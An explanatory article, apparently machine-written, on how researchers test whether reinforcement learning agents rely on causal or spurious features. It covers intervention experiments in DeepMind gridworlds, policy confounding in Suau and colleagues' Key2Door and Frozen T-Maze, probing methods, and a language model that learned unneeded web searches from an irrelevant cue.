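# Whether reinforcement learning agents track causal or spurious features of the state

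## What it means for an agent to track a variable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or the room around a robot. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

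An agent's reward depends on what it does, regardless of why. An agent that must fetch a key and then open a door may head for the door because it holds the key, or because it is in a part of the room where it always held the key during training. Either way, it earns full reward. The difference shows only when something breaks the link between holding the key and being in that place, for example when an episode (one run of the task) begins next to the door with the key still on the floor. Researchers have built small test environments that deliberately break such links.

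### States, policies and values

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's Spinning Up tutorial, makes this distinction and warns that the notation often puts "state" where "observation" would be correct. The difference matters a lot here because different states can produce the same observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what lies ahead of it. The same image of a door can match many places, and each place may call for a different action.

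A hidden variable is a fact about the world that matters to the task but is not shown in the current observation, such as whether the agent picked up a key ten steps ago. An agent can handle this by keeping an internal state, which it updates from its previous internal state, its last action and the new observation. In the simplest version, as Murphy notes, the internal state is the full record of past observations and actions. But the agent can also manage without memory if something in the current observation happens to be correlated with the hidden variable.

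A policy is the rule that turns the agent's information into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. This sum usually includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a shorter route to the same reward gives a higher return.

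A value function, V(s), gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows a particular policy. An action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both are predictions, and like actions, they can be right for the wrong reasons.

Algorithms also differ in the experience they learn from. On-policy agents rely entirely on fresh data from the latest policy (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy, and then collects the next batch with the updated policy. OpenAI's *Part 2* describes the update as maximizing a conservative estimate of how much performance will change.

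The deep Q-network (DQN) is an off-policy method that learns an action-value function from stored experience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented a version in which a replay memory holds the last N experiences and the algorithm trains on random samples from it, so one update can combine experiences from many earlier versions of the agent.

How an algorithm stores and reuses experience affects which correlations appear in its training data. Suppose an agent has settled on one route through a maze. PPO now trains almost entirely on that route. A large replay memory still contains data from early exploration, when the agent reached unusual places at unusual times, but a small one has already discarded it.

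### What a representation keeps and what it drops

A policy does not need every detail of the world. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each true state to an abstract state. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) defines a state representation in nearly the same way. Its function Φ keeps some of the variables that describe a situation and drops the others, so all situations that agree on the kept variables fall into one group. The group of a situation s is the set of all s′ with Φ(s′) = Φ(s).

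A policy or value function built on Φ treats all states in a group alike. If Φ keeps the agent's position but omits whether the agent has the key, then "at the door with the key" and "at the door without it" are in the same group, and the policy has to respond to both in the same way.

Dropping variables is usually good, since a robot that sorts parcels can ignore the colour of the ceiling. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if it loses no relevant information, meaning that for each action, all states in a group bring the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Grouping by position alone fails this test in the key task, because the door opens if the agent has the key and stays shut if it doesn't. But this failure is visible in the training data only if the agent reaches the door both with and without the key. If the agent always has the key when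 it gets there, grouping by position appears to pass the test.

A neural network's Φ is implicit in its weights, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behavior or from measurements of its internals.

### Setting a variable by hand

The definitions of causal and spurious features rest on the idea of an intervention. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, set out the standard machinery. Every variable gets an equation that says how it arises from earlier variables and from chance:

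X = f(U₁), Y = g(X, U₂), Z = h(X, Y, U₃)

Here the U's are the random terms. Conditioning, P(X = x | Y = y), gives the proportion of cases with X = x among those where Y took the value y without intervention. An intervention, do(Y = y), replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged. Y then no longer depends on X, so its value carries no information about X, and P(X = x | do(Y = y)) equals P(X = x), whereas P(X = x | Y = y) can be very different.

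A causal feature is a variable that affects reward or what happens next, so that setting it alone changes which action is best. A spurious feature is correlated with a causal feature in training, but setting it changes neither the reward nor what happens next. It can still predict reward perfectly throughout training, in which case an agent that uses it makes no errors there. When an agent follows a spurious feature instead of the intended one, that feature is a proxy.

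An agent can be said to track a variable if setting that variable by hand, while holding the rest of the agent's input fixed, changes what the agent does. If the variable is hidden, the change must come early enough for the agent to observe it, since a policy can't respond to information it never receives.

### An invented example: the lamp and the lock

Suppose an agent stands in front of a door that is unlocked in half of all episodes. The agent earns 1 for going through an unlocked door or for waiting at a locked one, and 0 otherwise. It can see both the lock and a lamp. The designer has wired the lamp to the lock so that, in training, the lamp is lit exactly when the door is unlocked.

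Four rules score 100%: "go if unlocked", "go if lit", "go if lit and unlocked", and "go if lit or unlocked". Their scores are the same because training contains only two situations, lit with unlocked and dark with locked, and all four rules agree on both.

Now cut the wire and let a coin toss set the lamp. In training P(unlocked | lit) was 1, and under the coin P(unlocked | do(lit)) is ½. The rule "go if lit" is right only when the lamp happens to match the lock. If the door is unlocked with probability p, that happens with probability p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½, whatever p is. The full picture, with p = ½, looks like this:

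| Rule | Lit but locked | Dark but unlocked | Score in training | Score with coin-toss lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go if unlocked | waits (right) | goes (right) | 100% | 100% |
| Go if lit | goes (wrong) | waits (wrong) | 100% | 50% |
| Go if lit and unlocked | waits (right) | waits (wrong) | 100% | 75% |
| Go if lit or unlocked | goes (wrong) | goes (right) | 100% | 75% |

Two different rules both give an average score of 75%, so an experimenter has to look at the mismatched situations one by one. Which variable the experimenter sets also matters. If the experimenter unlocks the door by hand but leaves the wire in place, the lamp also lights, and every rule in the table gives "go". The test can distinguish the rules only if the lamp's state doesn't match the lock's.

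All of these rules already earn the maximum reward in every training episode, so training reward can't be used to distinguish them, and more episodes of the same kind would not help. Which rule the agent learns depends on its biases: the network's architecture, its starting weights, how easily it can pick out a lamp or a lock from raw pixels, and what it learned before.

There is evidence that such biases are systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, and trained some of them to reach a second one in a later stage. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes with two objects. The training objective does not constrain that choice for new pairs of objects, yet preference scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object agents more often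 reached first in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, and values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, and an agent with a different architecture might well have the opposite preferences.

### Where the correlations come from

In the lamp example, the designer's layout creates the correlation. Déletang and colleagues deliberately built the same kind of correlation into a maze, where the floor, grass or sand, always matched the side where the reward lay. Such a correlation holds whatever the agent does. The agent will never find a lit lamp beside a locked door, however much it explores, so the designer has to add the missing combinations.

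An agent's own habits can create a correlation that the designer didn't build into the environment. Suppose the lamp comes on when the agent steps on a certain floor plate, and the agent's usual route crosses the plate only after it has unlocked the door. The lamp and the lock become correlated once the agent settles into that route, though they weren't early in training, when it wandered. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, and the choice between fresh and stored experience should matter most in such cases.

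A third source is a demonstrator, an expert whose recorded actions some agents learn to copy. If the expert switches the lamp on whenever they have decided to go through the door, the lamp predicts the expert's action perfectly. The imitator may then learn to wait for the lamp before going through, even when no one is there to switch it on. It would be treating an effect of the expert's decision as a reason to act. A dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes is a real-world example.

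### What counts as evidence

The simplest evidence comes from putting the trained agent in out-of-distribution situations, meaning situations drawn differently from those in training, and measuring how well it does. This test is the closest to how agents are used in practice. A drop in reward shows that the policy depended on something that has changed, but it seldom shows what, because a new maze tends to differ from the old one in many ways at once, and the agent may simply be bad at finding its way around unfamiliar corridors. A good score can also mislead, because an agent following any of the four rules will score well if lamp and lock still agree in the new maze. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that two models with identical behaviour may run on very different computations, one robust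 and the other a brittle shortcut.

Behaviour after an intervention is stronger evidence, because only one thing changes. Déletang and colleagues use a simulator that can rewind an episode, alter a single element and run it forward again with the same random seed. They can even make changes the agent would never cause itself, such as placing a lava tile next to it. If the agent's choice changes, the altered variable caused the change, at least in that situation. In their grass and sand maze, moving the reward showed whether an agent followed the floor or the reward, which watching it succeed could not show.

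The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the variable before testing it. Showing that an agent ignores the position of the reward does not show what it follows instead, and Déletang and colleagues concede that finding this out can be much harder. The method also cannot distinguish a network that never encodes the lock from one that encodes it but does not use it, and these are different problems for anyone who wants to repair the agent.

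Measurements inside the network address that gap, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the door is unlocked, from the network's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this limitation at length for language models. In one experiment it covers, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which every example had the same value of a property, so that the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting models. In another, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily reduce performance much.

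The same caution applies, perhaps more strongly, to an agent trained under a perfect correlation. A probe for "unlocked" fit on training episodes may succeed by detecting the lamp's state instead, so researchers should test it on episodes where the lamp doesn't match the lock. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too simple to extract information the agent does represent.

To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on its activations. One of the two methods that Barez and colleagues describe is to remove the property. If h is the vector of activations and w is the direction the probe has found, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which deletes the component along w, and then observes the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour clearly deteriorates, that suggests the information mattered, although the deletion may have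 damaged something else. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

The alternative is patching, in which the experimenter records the probe's component of the activations in an episode with an unlocked door and copies it into an episode with a locked door, without changing the lamp. If the agent then goes to the door, that component carries information about the lock that the policy acts on.

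## Intervening on floors, positions and doors in gridworlds

Déletang and colleagues tested their rewind-and-alter method in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time. They address six questions an analyst might ask about an agent. Three bear directly on causal and spurious features: whether an agent follows the floor or the reward, how an agent without memory retains a fact it can no longer see, and whether an agent fetches a key because the door is shut.

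They trained the agents with IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent collect experience for one central learner. Some agents were recurrent, meaning the network passes an internal state from each step to the next, and others had no such memory.

The tests treat each network as a black box, so the analyst changes the world and never looks at the weights. Google DeepMind later released code for such tests, called the *agent debugger*. It stores a moment of an episode as a "node", which contains the complete state of the environment and the agent's internal state. The analyst can edit the node, or force the agent's next few actions and then hand control back to the policy.

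The agents draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so Déletang and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts (complete episodes) per condition. They converted the outcome counts into probabilities with a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary rollouts of every outcome to the real ones, so no estimate is exactly 0 or 1. The values 0.996 and 0.004 appear often in their results and probably mean that every rollout ended the same way.

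### A floor that predicts the pill

The grass-sand maze has the shape of a T. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, walks to the crossbar and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at one of the two ends. The floor is either all grass or all sand, which makes four possible layouts. Agent A trained on only two of them, in which each floor always went with the same side. Agent B trained on all four. (The report's text and its table of results disagree about which floor went with which side, but the effects are the same either way.)

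In ordinary episodes, agents A and B both went to the pill with probability about 0.99, so they were indistinguishable. When Déletang and colleagues set the side of the pill by hand, independently of the floor, B still went to the pill with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability about 0.5.

A's success rate of 0.5 comes from following the floor, not from choosing at random. If the pill's side is independent of the floor, then half the time the pill is on the side that went with that floor in training, and A succeeds in about 99% of those cases. For the average to be 0.5, A must go the wrong way in almost all the other cases. If A turned at random when the floor and the pill's side didn't match, it would score about 0.75.

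The floor is a spurious feature in the strict sense. According to Google DeepMind's level file, the type of world determines both the floor and the pill's position, and neither affects the other. Replacing the grass with sand would therefore not move the pill.

The difference between watching and intervening can be written out. Let T be the side where the agent ends up, R the side of the pill and F the floor. Watching gives

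P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

and setting the pill by hand gives

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

The second line is the adjustment formula, which differs from the first line only in the last factor. The first line weights each floor by how often it accompanies a pill on the left. The second uses the floor's overall frequency, because a pill placed by hand carries no information about the floor. Averaging over F is enough here because the type of world can affect the agent's turn only through the pill and the floor.

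Suppose agent A follows the floor perfectly. Then P(T = left | F = f, R = left) is 1 for the "left" floor and 0 for the other. In the correlated maze, a pill on the left always comes with the "left" floor, so observation gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The intervention gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. For agent B, both conditional probabilities are close to 1, so the result is close to 1 however they are weighted.

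In the correlated maze, an analyst cannot compute the effect from recordings alone. The formula's sum includes the agent's behaviour when the pill is on the left and the floor indicates right, and no recording contains such an episode, so the simulator has to create it. Recordings would be sufficient if they contained enough episodes of all four layouts, even in unequal proportions.

In the released code, a single setting controls how strongly the pill's position correlates with the floor. It is the probability that the pill is on its usual side, so 1.0 gives only the two correlated layouts and 0.5 makes the pill's position independent of the floor. Agent A was trained at 1.0 and agent B at 0.5. The experiment did not test how A would have turned out if, say, one training episode in ten had broken the pattern.

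A similar failure occurs in the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle normally moves with the ball, so its height predicts where the ball is. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that reaches the maximum score in the normal game. When the opponent's paddle is hidden, the agent moves down in a situation where it previously chose correctly, and misses the ball. This suggests that the agent relied on the paddle, although the test isolates the cause less well than the maze test does. The agent has never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle, and unfamiliar images can disrupt a network for many reasons. Moving the pill to the other end of the maze only combines familiar elements in a new way.

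### Remembering by walking along a wall

The floor is informative in the floor-memory maze because a patch of grass or sand at the start indicates which end of the crossbar holds the reward. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so by the time it has to turn, the patch is out of sight and has become a hidden variable.

Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with internal memory and one without. The agent without memory also solved the task, even though nothing in the environment at the junction indicated which kind of floor it had seen. It stored the cue in its own position by walking along one wall of the corridor after seeing one kind of floor and along the opposite wall after seeing the other. At the junction, it turned according to the wall it was next to.

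To confirm this, the experimenters left the cue unchanged, moved the agent to the other wall partway down the corridor, and let it continue. The agent with internal memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The memoryless agent reached it with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

These figures are far below one half, so the push reversed the agent's choice instead of erasing it. This is expected, because an agent without memory that stands by the left wall receives the same observation whether it walked there or was put there, so it must behave as it does in episodes with the other cue. A perfect wall-follower would score close to zero after both cues, so the 0.107 is harder to explain. The agent may sometimes have drifted back across the corridor, since it samples its actions.

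The released layout shows why this habit was so easy to learn. The corridor is three cells wide, and the agent starts in the middle row beside the coloured tile. The shortest route to either reward takes six steps, three along the corridor and three sideways, and the sideways steps can come at any point. If the agent takes one at the start, while it can still see the tile, it then walks along the wall and loses no time. The same file also contains a version with a corridor one cell wide, where this is impossible because the agent has no room to move sideways.

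If the experimenter swaps the patch at the start, the memoryless agent goes to the other end, so the cue is a cause of its choice, but only through the agent's position. An experimenter who intervenes on position alone, late in the episode, would conclude that the agent follows a wall and ignores the floor. Both findings are correct, and they describe different parts of the same causal chain. The correlation between wall and cue is also a case of policy confounding, since it exists only as long as the agent keeps to its own route. Using position to remember the cue works well until something moves the agent.

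That agents do this without any instruction is not peculiar to one maze. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of it. They call an observation o an artifact of an earlier observation o′ if seeing o guarantees that o′ came before:

P(O_t′ = o′ | O_t = o) = 1 for some earlier time t′

Their example of an artifact is a folded page corner, which shows that someone has read up to that page. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one observation can be dropped from it without losing information about what the agent will observe next. In the DeepMind maze, standing by the left wall also guarantees something about the past, but that guarantee depends on the agent's policy as well as on the environment.

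Martin and colleagues then measured how much internal capacity such marks can replace. Their agents looked for a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path on the ground. A linear agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than one with 64 weights per action did without a path. Without a path, linear agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal. They ran each setting with 30 random initializations. The reward function was the same in both settings and included no bonus for following a path.

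In one of the experiments, the agent made the path itself by leaving a trail that slowly faded. The trail raised total reward at almost every capacity, but the strict test for external memory (a smaller agent with the trail doing at least as well as a larger one without it) reached statistical significance only at 256 weights. Not every benefit came from following a path. A random path and a set of geometric landmarks also helped some agents, probably because they made places easier to tell apart. Comparing agents trained with and without a path can't separate these uses as sharply as a push can separate wall from cue, because the two groups learned different policies from the beginning.

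### A key for an open door

The key-door experiment asks about a cause that works through the agent's own behaviour. A small room contains a key, and a door leads from it to the reward. If the door is closed, the agent needs the key. If it is open, the agent can walk straight through. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B trained with closed doors only. (They are not the A and B of the grass-sand maze.)

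When Déletang and colleagues set the door to open, agent A still took the key with probability 0.513 and agent B with probability 0.996. With the door closed, A took the key with probability 0.998. So the door affects whether A takes the key but has hardly any effect on B.

B still succeeds when the door is open, although it has never seen an open door. It picks up the key, which it doesn't need, and then walks through the doorway. We therefore can't tell from its success rate that B ignores the door, but we can tell from its travel time. In the released layout, the agent and the key start in random cells of a 3 × 3 room. Walking directly to the reward through an open door takes four steps on average, and going by way of the key takes six.

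A still picked up the key at a rate of 0.513 when the door was open, even though it didn't need it. Some pickups are accidental, since the key may lie on the agent's way. In the released layout, an agent that took a fixed shortest route and ignored the key would step on it in 25% of open-door episodes. An agent that always chose a shortest route through the key when one existed would do so in 37.5%. A's rate is well above both. If the tested room had the same layout, A made a detour for a useless key in at least about one in eight open-door episodes. A takes the door into account, but not completely.

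The door affects reward in two ways. An open door lets the agent through, and the door also affects whether the agent takes the key, which in turn affects whether it gets the reward. Comparing success with open and closed doors mixes these two effects, and in this room it shows almost no difference because A succeeds nearly every time with either door. To measure how much this sensitivity to the door matters for reward, the experimenters isolated the effect through the key by calculating a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's influence that passes through one chosen chain of variables.

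Let D be the door, K whether the agent takes the key, and R whether it gets the reward. The calculation lets the agent decide about the key as it would if the door were in state d, while the door that it actually meets is open or closed at random as usual:

f(d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

No ordinary episode looks like this, since it combines a decision made for one door with whatever door happens to be there. The formula builds it from two quantities that the simulator can measure separately. For A, the probability of reward is 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it. The second number is close to one half because about half the doors are open and need no key. If A decides as it does for closed doors,

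f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978

and if it decides as it does for open doors,

f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234, the product of the effects at the two steps in the chain. A closed door raises the probability of taking the key by 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485, and the key raises the probability of reward by 0.979 − 0.497 = 0.482.

The same calculation gives about 0.001 for B. The key is valuable to B too, but the door barely changes what B does, so the product is close to zero.

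These numbers don't measure which agent is better. A, which uses the causal feature, shows the larger effect, but this also makes it more vulnerable to errors in seeing the door. If a fault made every door look open, A's success rate in a world with both kinds of door would fall to about 74%, while B's would barely change. B's habit of always taking the key is wasteful when doors are open, but it is safer if the agent can't rely on seeing the door correctly.

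### Useless actions that don't spoil the result

Language models that use tools can develop something very like B's superfluous key. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to answer questions with the option of searching the web or running Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and usually called for a search, and half were mathematical. The researchers attached an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling an entry in a web index, to all the factual questions. They then gave the model new mathematics questions, each once with the cue and once without. This test works like the grass-sand test, with the cue replacing the floor and the choice of tool replacing the turn.

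The table lists how often the model searched the web on mathematics questions, which do not require a search, and how often it answered correctly. DeepMath is the harder of the two question sets.

| Cue seen in training | Questions | Searches, without → with cue | Correct, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| Web index tag | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
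| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |

With the web index tag, unneeded searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 percentage points while accuracy changed by little more than one point, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the increase. Accuracy clearly fell with the answer-format instruction, but that instruction also specified the format of the reply, so the searches may not have caused the drop.

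Yang and colleagues also tested levels of correlation between the two extremes used in the grass-sand maze. They used the answer-format instruction as the cue and varied the proportion of cued training questions that were paired with the search tool. On DeepMath, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when all cued questions were paired with the tool and by 11.7 points when 80% were. At 70%, the effect disappeared. If this holds more widely, a fairly modest number of counterexamples would prevent a shortcut, and designers wouldn't have to balance every layout. But each condition was a single training run, so the threshold is very rough and may well differ for other agents.

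The effect appeared only for a tool that the model had learned to use. When the researchers attached cues that looked like program code to the mathematics questions, the model did not start running Python on factual questions. Its accuracy on mathematics had barely improved in training, whereas its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to about 75%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. An agent may therefore fail to learn a correlation that is perfect in the training data. In the grass-sand case, A's failure may have depended on A having first learned to reach the pill reliably.

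### Finding the variable to change

All of these experiments began with someone already suspecting the right variable, and Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to automate this step. For example, pushing the wall-following agent sideways makes its behaviour understandable, but its success rate gives no reason to try this.

In worlds this small, trying every starting layout could replace some of the guessing. The released key-door room has only 144 starting layouts (2 door states × 9 cells for the agent × 8 remaining cells for the key), and a program could run all of them. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the size of the world that this soon becomes impossible.

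In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each action of a trained agent and record how the total reward changes. An algorithm then compresses all the states and actions in an episode into a single summary variable, Z. The algorithm learns Z so that a simple model, in which only Z affects the reward, responds to the shifts in nearly the same way as the real system. The analyst can then see which variables, at which moments, contribute most to Z.

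The method found patterns that no one had supplied as hypotheses. One agent had learned to swing a pendulum upright, and the method showed that it did better swinging clockwise than counterclockwise, even though the task is symmetrical between left and right. In simulated robot table tennis, the method linked low rewards to episodes in which the arm swung forward too early.

However, the method would not have detected agent A's reliance on the floor in the grass-sand maze. It intervenes only on actions, so the pill would still have been on the side that the floor indicated in every episode. The method explains differences in reward, and following the floor does not reduce reward as long as that correlation holds. An automated search would have to alter the environment as well to expose this kind of reliance. The method also needs adapting for agents that choose among a few discrete moves,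 as gridworld agents do, and for those that take raw images as input.

The other limitation Déletang and colleagues name is that they did not quantify the uncertainty of their estimates. The uncertainty from noise between rollouts is easy to calculate. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of a probability near one half is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.016, so the gap between A's 0.513 and B's 0.996 in the key-door room is too large to be sampling noise. For agents whose runs are longer and harder to repeat, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, toss a coin at each eligible decision within a run to decide whether to intervene, then estimate the effects from the results.

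Each result describes one trained network, so more rollouts would not show how much training runs differ. A network with the same architecture and training layouts but different starting weights might have learned something else. This hardly matters for agent B in the grass-sand maze, because its training penalized every rule except following the pill. Agent A's training, however, was equally compatible with relying on the floor or the pill. Its result shows that an agent trained this way can come to rely on the floor, but finding out how often that happens would require training many networks.

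## Using position in place of the key

An agent that always fetches a key and then takes the same route to a door has the key by the time it is partway along that route. Even if it can remember picking up the key, it can rely on its position instead without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues built a gridworld called Key2Door to test whether agents do this.

In Key2Door, the key is near the left end of the corridor and the door is at the right end. The agent observes only its location, but it can infer whether it has visited the key from a record of its recent observations. Every training episode starts near the key. In the first cells, the agent may or may not have the key, so it needs the record there. From the third cell onward, an agent that takes the shortest route always has the key. In the test, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. It should fetch the key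 first, but an agent that relies on position will head for the door.

The rules of the corridor allow an agent to reach the door without the key. This never happens in training, but only because the agent's own policy avoids it, so the correlation between being at the door and having the key is a case of policy confounding. The memoryless agent in DeepMind's floor-memory maze used its position to store a cue because it had no other way to keep it. The Key2Door agent is able to remember, but doesn't need to because of how it habitually behaves.

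*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) measures how the correlation between location and having the key grows as the policy improves. This version of Key2Door has seven locations, numbered 0 to 6, and the agent starts at location 2 and has to go left for the key. An agent that moves at random already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6, next to the door. If it takes the best action 70% of the time, the figure is 98.2%, and at 90% it is 99.9%. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the layout, and a better policy makes it almost perfect. At 90%, at most about one visit in a thousand provides any evidence that the key matters.

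### Representations that work for one route

To define the problem precisely, Suau and colleagues describe each state s by the values of a set of variables. If the current observation leaves out something relevant, these variables include the whole history of observations and actions. A representation Φ is Markov, meaning that it loses no relevant information, if for all states s and s′ and every action a,

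R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Σ T(s″ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Here T(s″ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s″, and the sum runs over all states s″ that Φ puts in the same group as s′. The first condition is about rewards, and the second is about transitions.

A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any of its variables would make it non-Markov. Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a second gridworld, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the starting cell, crosses the maze and chooses between a green goal and a purple goal. It receives a reward of +1 for the goal that matches the signal, −1 for the other goal and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. The minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location, because the agent needs both to predict the reward.

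These definitions cover every possible state, including many that a trained agent never visits. A representation is π-Markov, or Markov relative to the policy π, if the same two conditions hold for the states that π visits and the actions it takes there:

R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a) for every visited s and every a with π(a | s) > 0

and likewise for the transitions. This is a much weaker requirement. If a policy makes the agent stand still forever, for example, a representation with no variables at all is π-Markov, because the same thing happens at every step.

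A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal one, and it sometimes needs fewer. In the Frozen T-Maze, an optimal agent can go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follow the upper or lower lane to the matching goal. After the first move, its location reveals which signal it saw, so location alone is π-Markov. This holds only if the two routes don't overlap. Other routes are equally short, and if an agent's green and purple routes shared a cell, it would still need the signal there.

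### What the theorem proves

Suau and colleagues call a representation Φ confounded by a policy π if, for some states and some action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or the corresponding inequality holds for transitions. The left side describes the states that the policy actually visits. For the right side, the experimenter sets the variables in Φ by hand and considers every state with those values, whether or not the policy ever visits it.

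In the Frozen T-Maze, let L be the agent's location. Leaving aside the cost of each step, under the optimal policy

R(L = green goal) = +1

because an agent that gets to the green goal has always seen the green signal. But

R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1

because an agent placed there by hand may have seen either signal. If the signals are equally likely, the average is 0. Location isn't irrelevant to the reward, since it determines which goal the agent reaches. It just can't replace the signal once something other than the policy has decided where the agent is.

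By Theorem 1, π confounds any π-Markov representation that needs only some of the variables in a minimal representation. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose location alone were not confounded. Then setting the location by hand would give the same rewards and transitions as observing it under the policy. The intervention covers every state with that location, so all of those states would have the same rewards and transitions, whichever signal the agent had seen. Location alone would then be Markov by definition, and the pair of signal and location could not be minimal.

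The theorem shows that if an agent drops the signal, its representation is correct only while the policy keeps producing the same correlation. The theorem does not imply that the agent will drop the signal, because an agent on the optimal route can keep using it and earn the same reward.

A policy can also make a completely irrelevant variable useful. Suau and colleagues describe a maze with a fixed start, where the agent sees its location and a clock. If the agent always makes the same moves, it is always in the same cell at step 7, so it can choose its actions from the clock alone. No minimal representation contains the clock, because the time does not determine the location under a policy with any randomness.

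### What PPO and DQN agents learned

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in the Frozen T-Maze, Key2Door and a third gridworld called Diversion, with 10 random seeds each. During training they regularly tested the agents in an altered version of each environment that forces them off their usual route.

| Environment | What the agent observes | What its usual route makes redundant | Altered version |
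|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Location, and the signal at the start | The signal | Ice makes the agent slide from one lane to the other |
| Key2Door | Location | Whether it has visited the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Column and row | The row | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

Diversion shows that the problem can occur without a hidden variable. The agent sees an eight-digit vector, with seven digits for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row digit never changes along it, and the agent can ignore that digit even though it is visible.

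In all three environments, PPO's return in the altered version first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on one route. So the PPO agents at one stage had a policy that worked fairly well away from the usual route, but lost it with further training. This loss did not show up in the training return. DQN agents still performed optimally in both versions long after they had found the best route.

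Suau and colleagues tested directly whether agents in the Frozen T-Maze had stopped using the signal, since the falling return alone doesn't show this. They switched the signal in the agent's record from green to purple, left the rest of the record unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the effect was negligible. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's choice in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps, this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence on the first move had grown. The record covers the last 10 observations and the route takes about eight steps, so the signal was still in the network's input when it no longer affected the choice in the top right cell.

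The evidence from Key2Door is somewhat less direct. An agent that starts near the door has almost no record of earlier locations, and it never saw such a short record in that part of the corridor during training, so the unfamiliar input might have disrupted the network. The 2025 version removes this doubt by adding a digit to the observation that shows whether the agent has the key. PPO agents trained with a common implementation setting still failed the test. (Suau attributes this to how that setting alters the advantage function, a quantity that PPO uses in its updates.)

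Suau and colleagues attribute the agent's loss of an ability it already had to forgetting. Once nearly all the training data come from one route, updates no longer penalize the network for ignoring the signal. The weights that used the signal can then drift or change to serve another purpose. They add that confounding early in training could instead keep the agent from finding a better policy at all.

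### Old experience, exploration and noise

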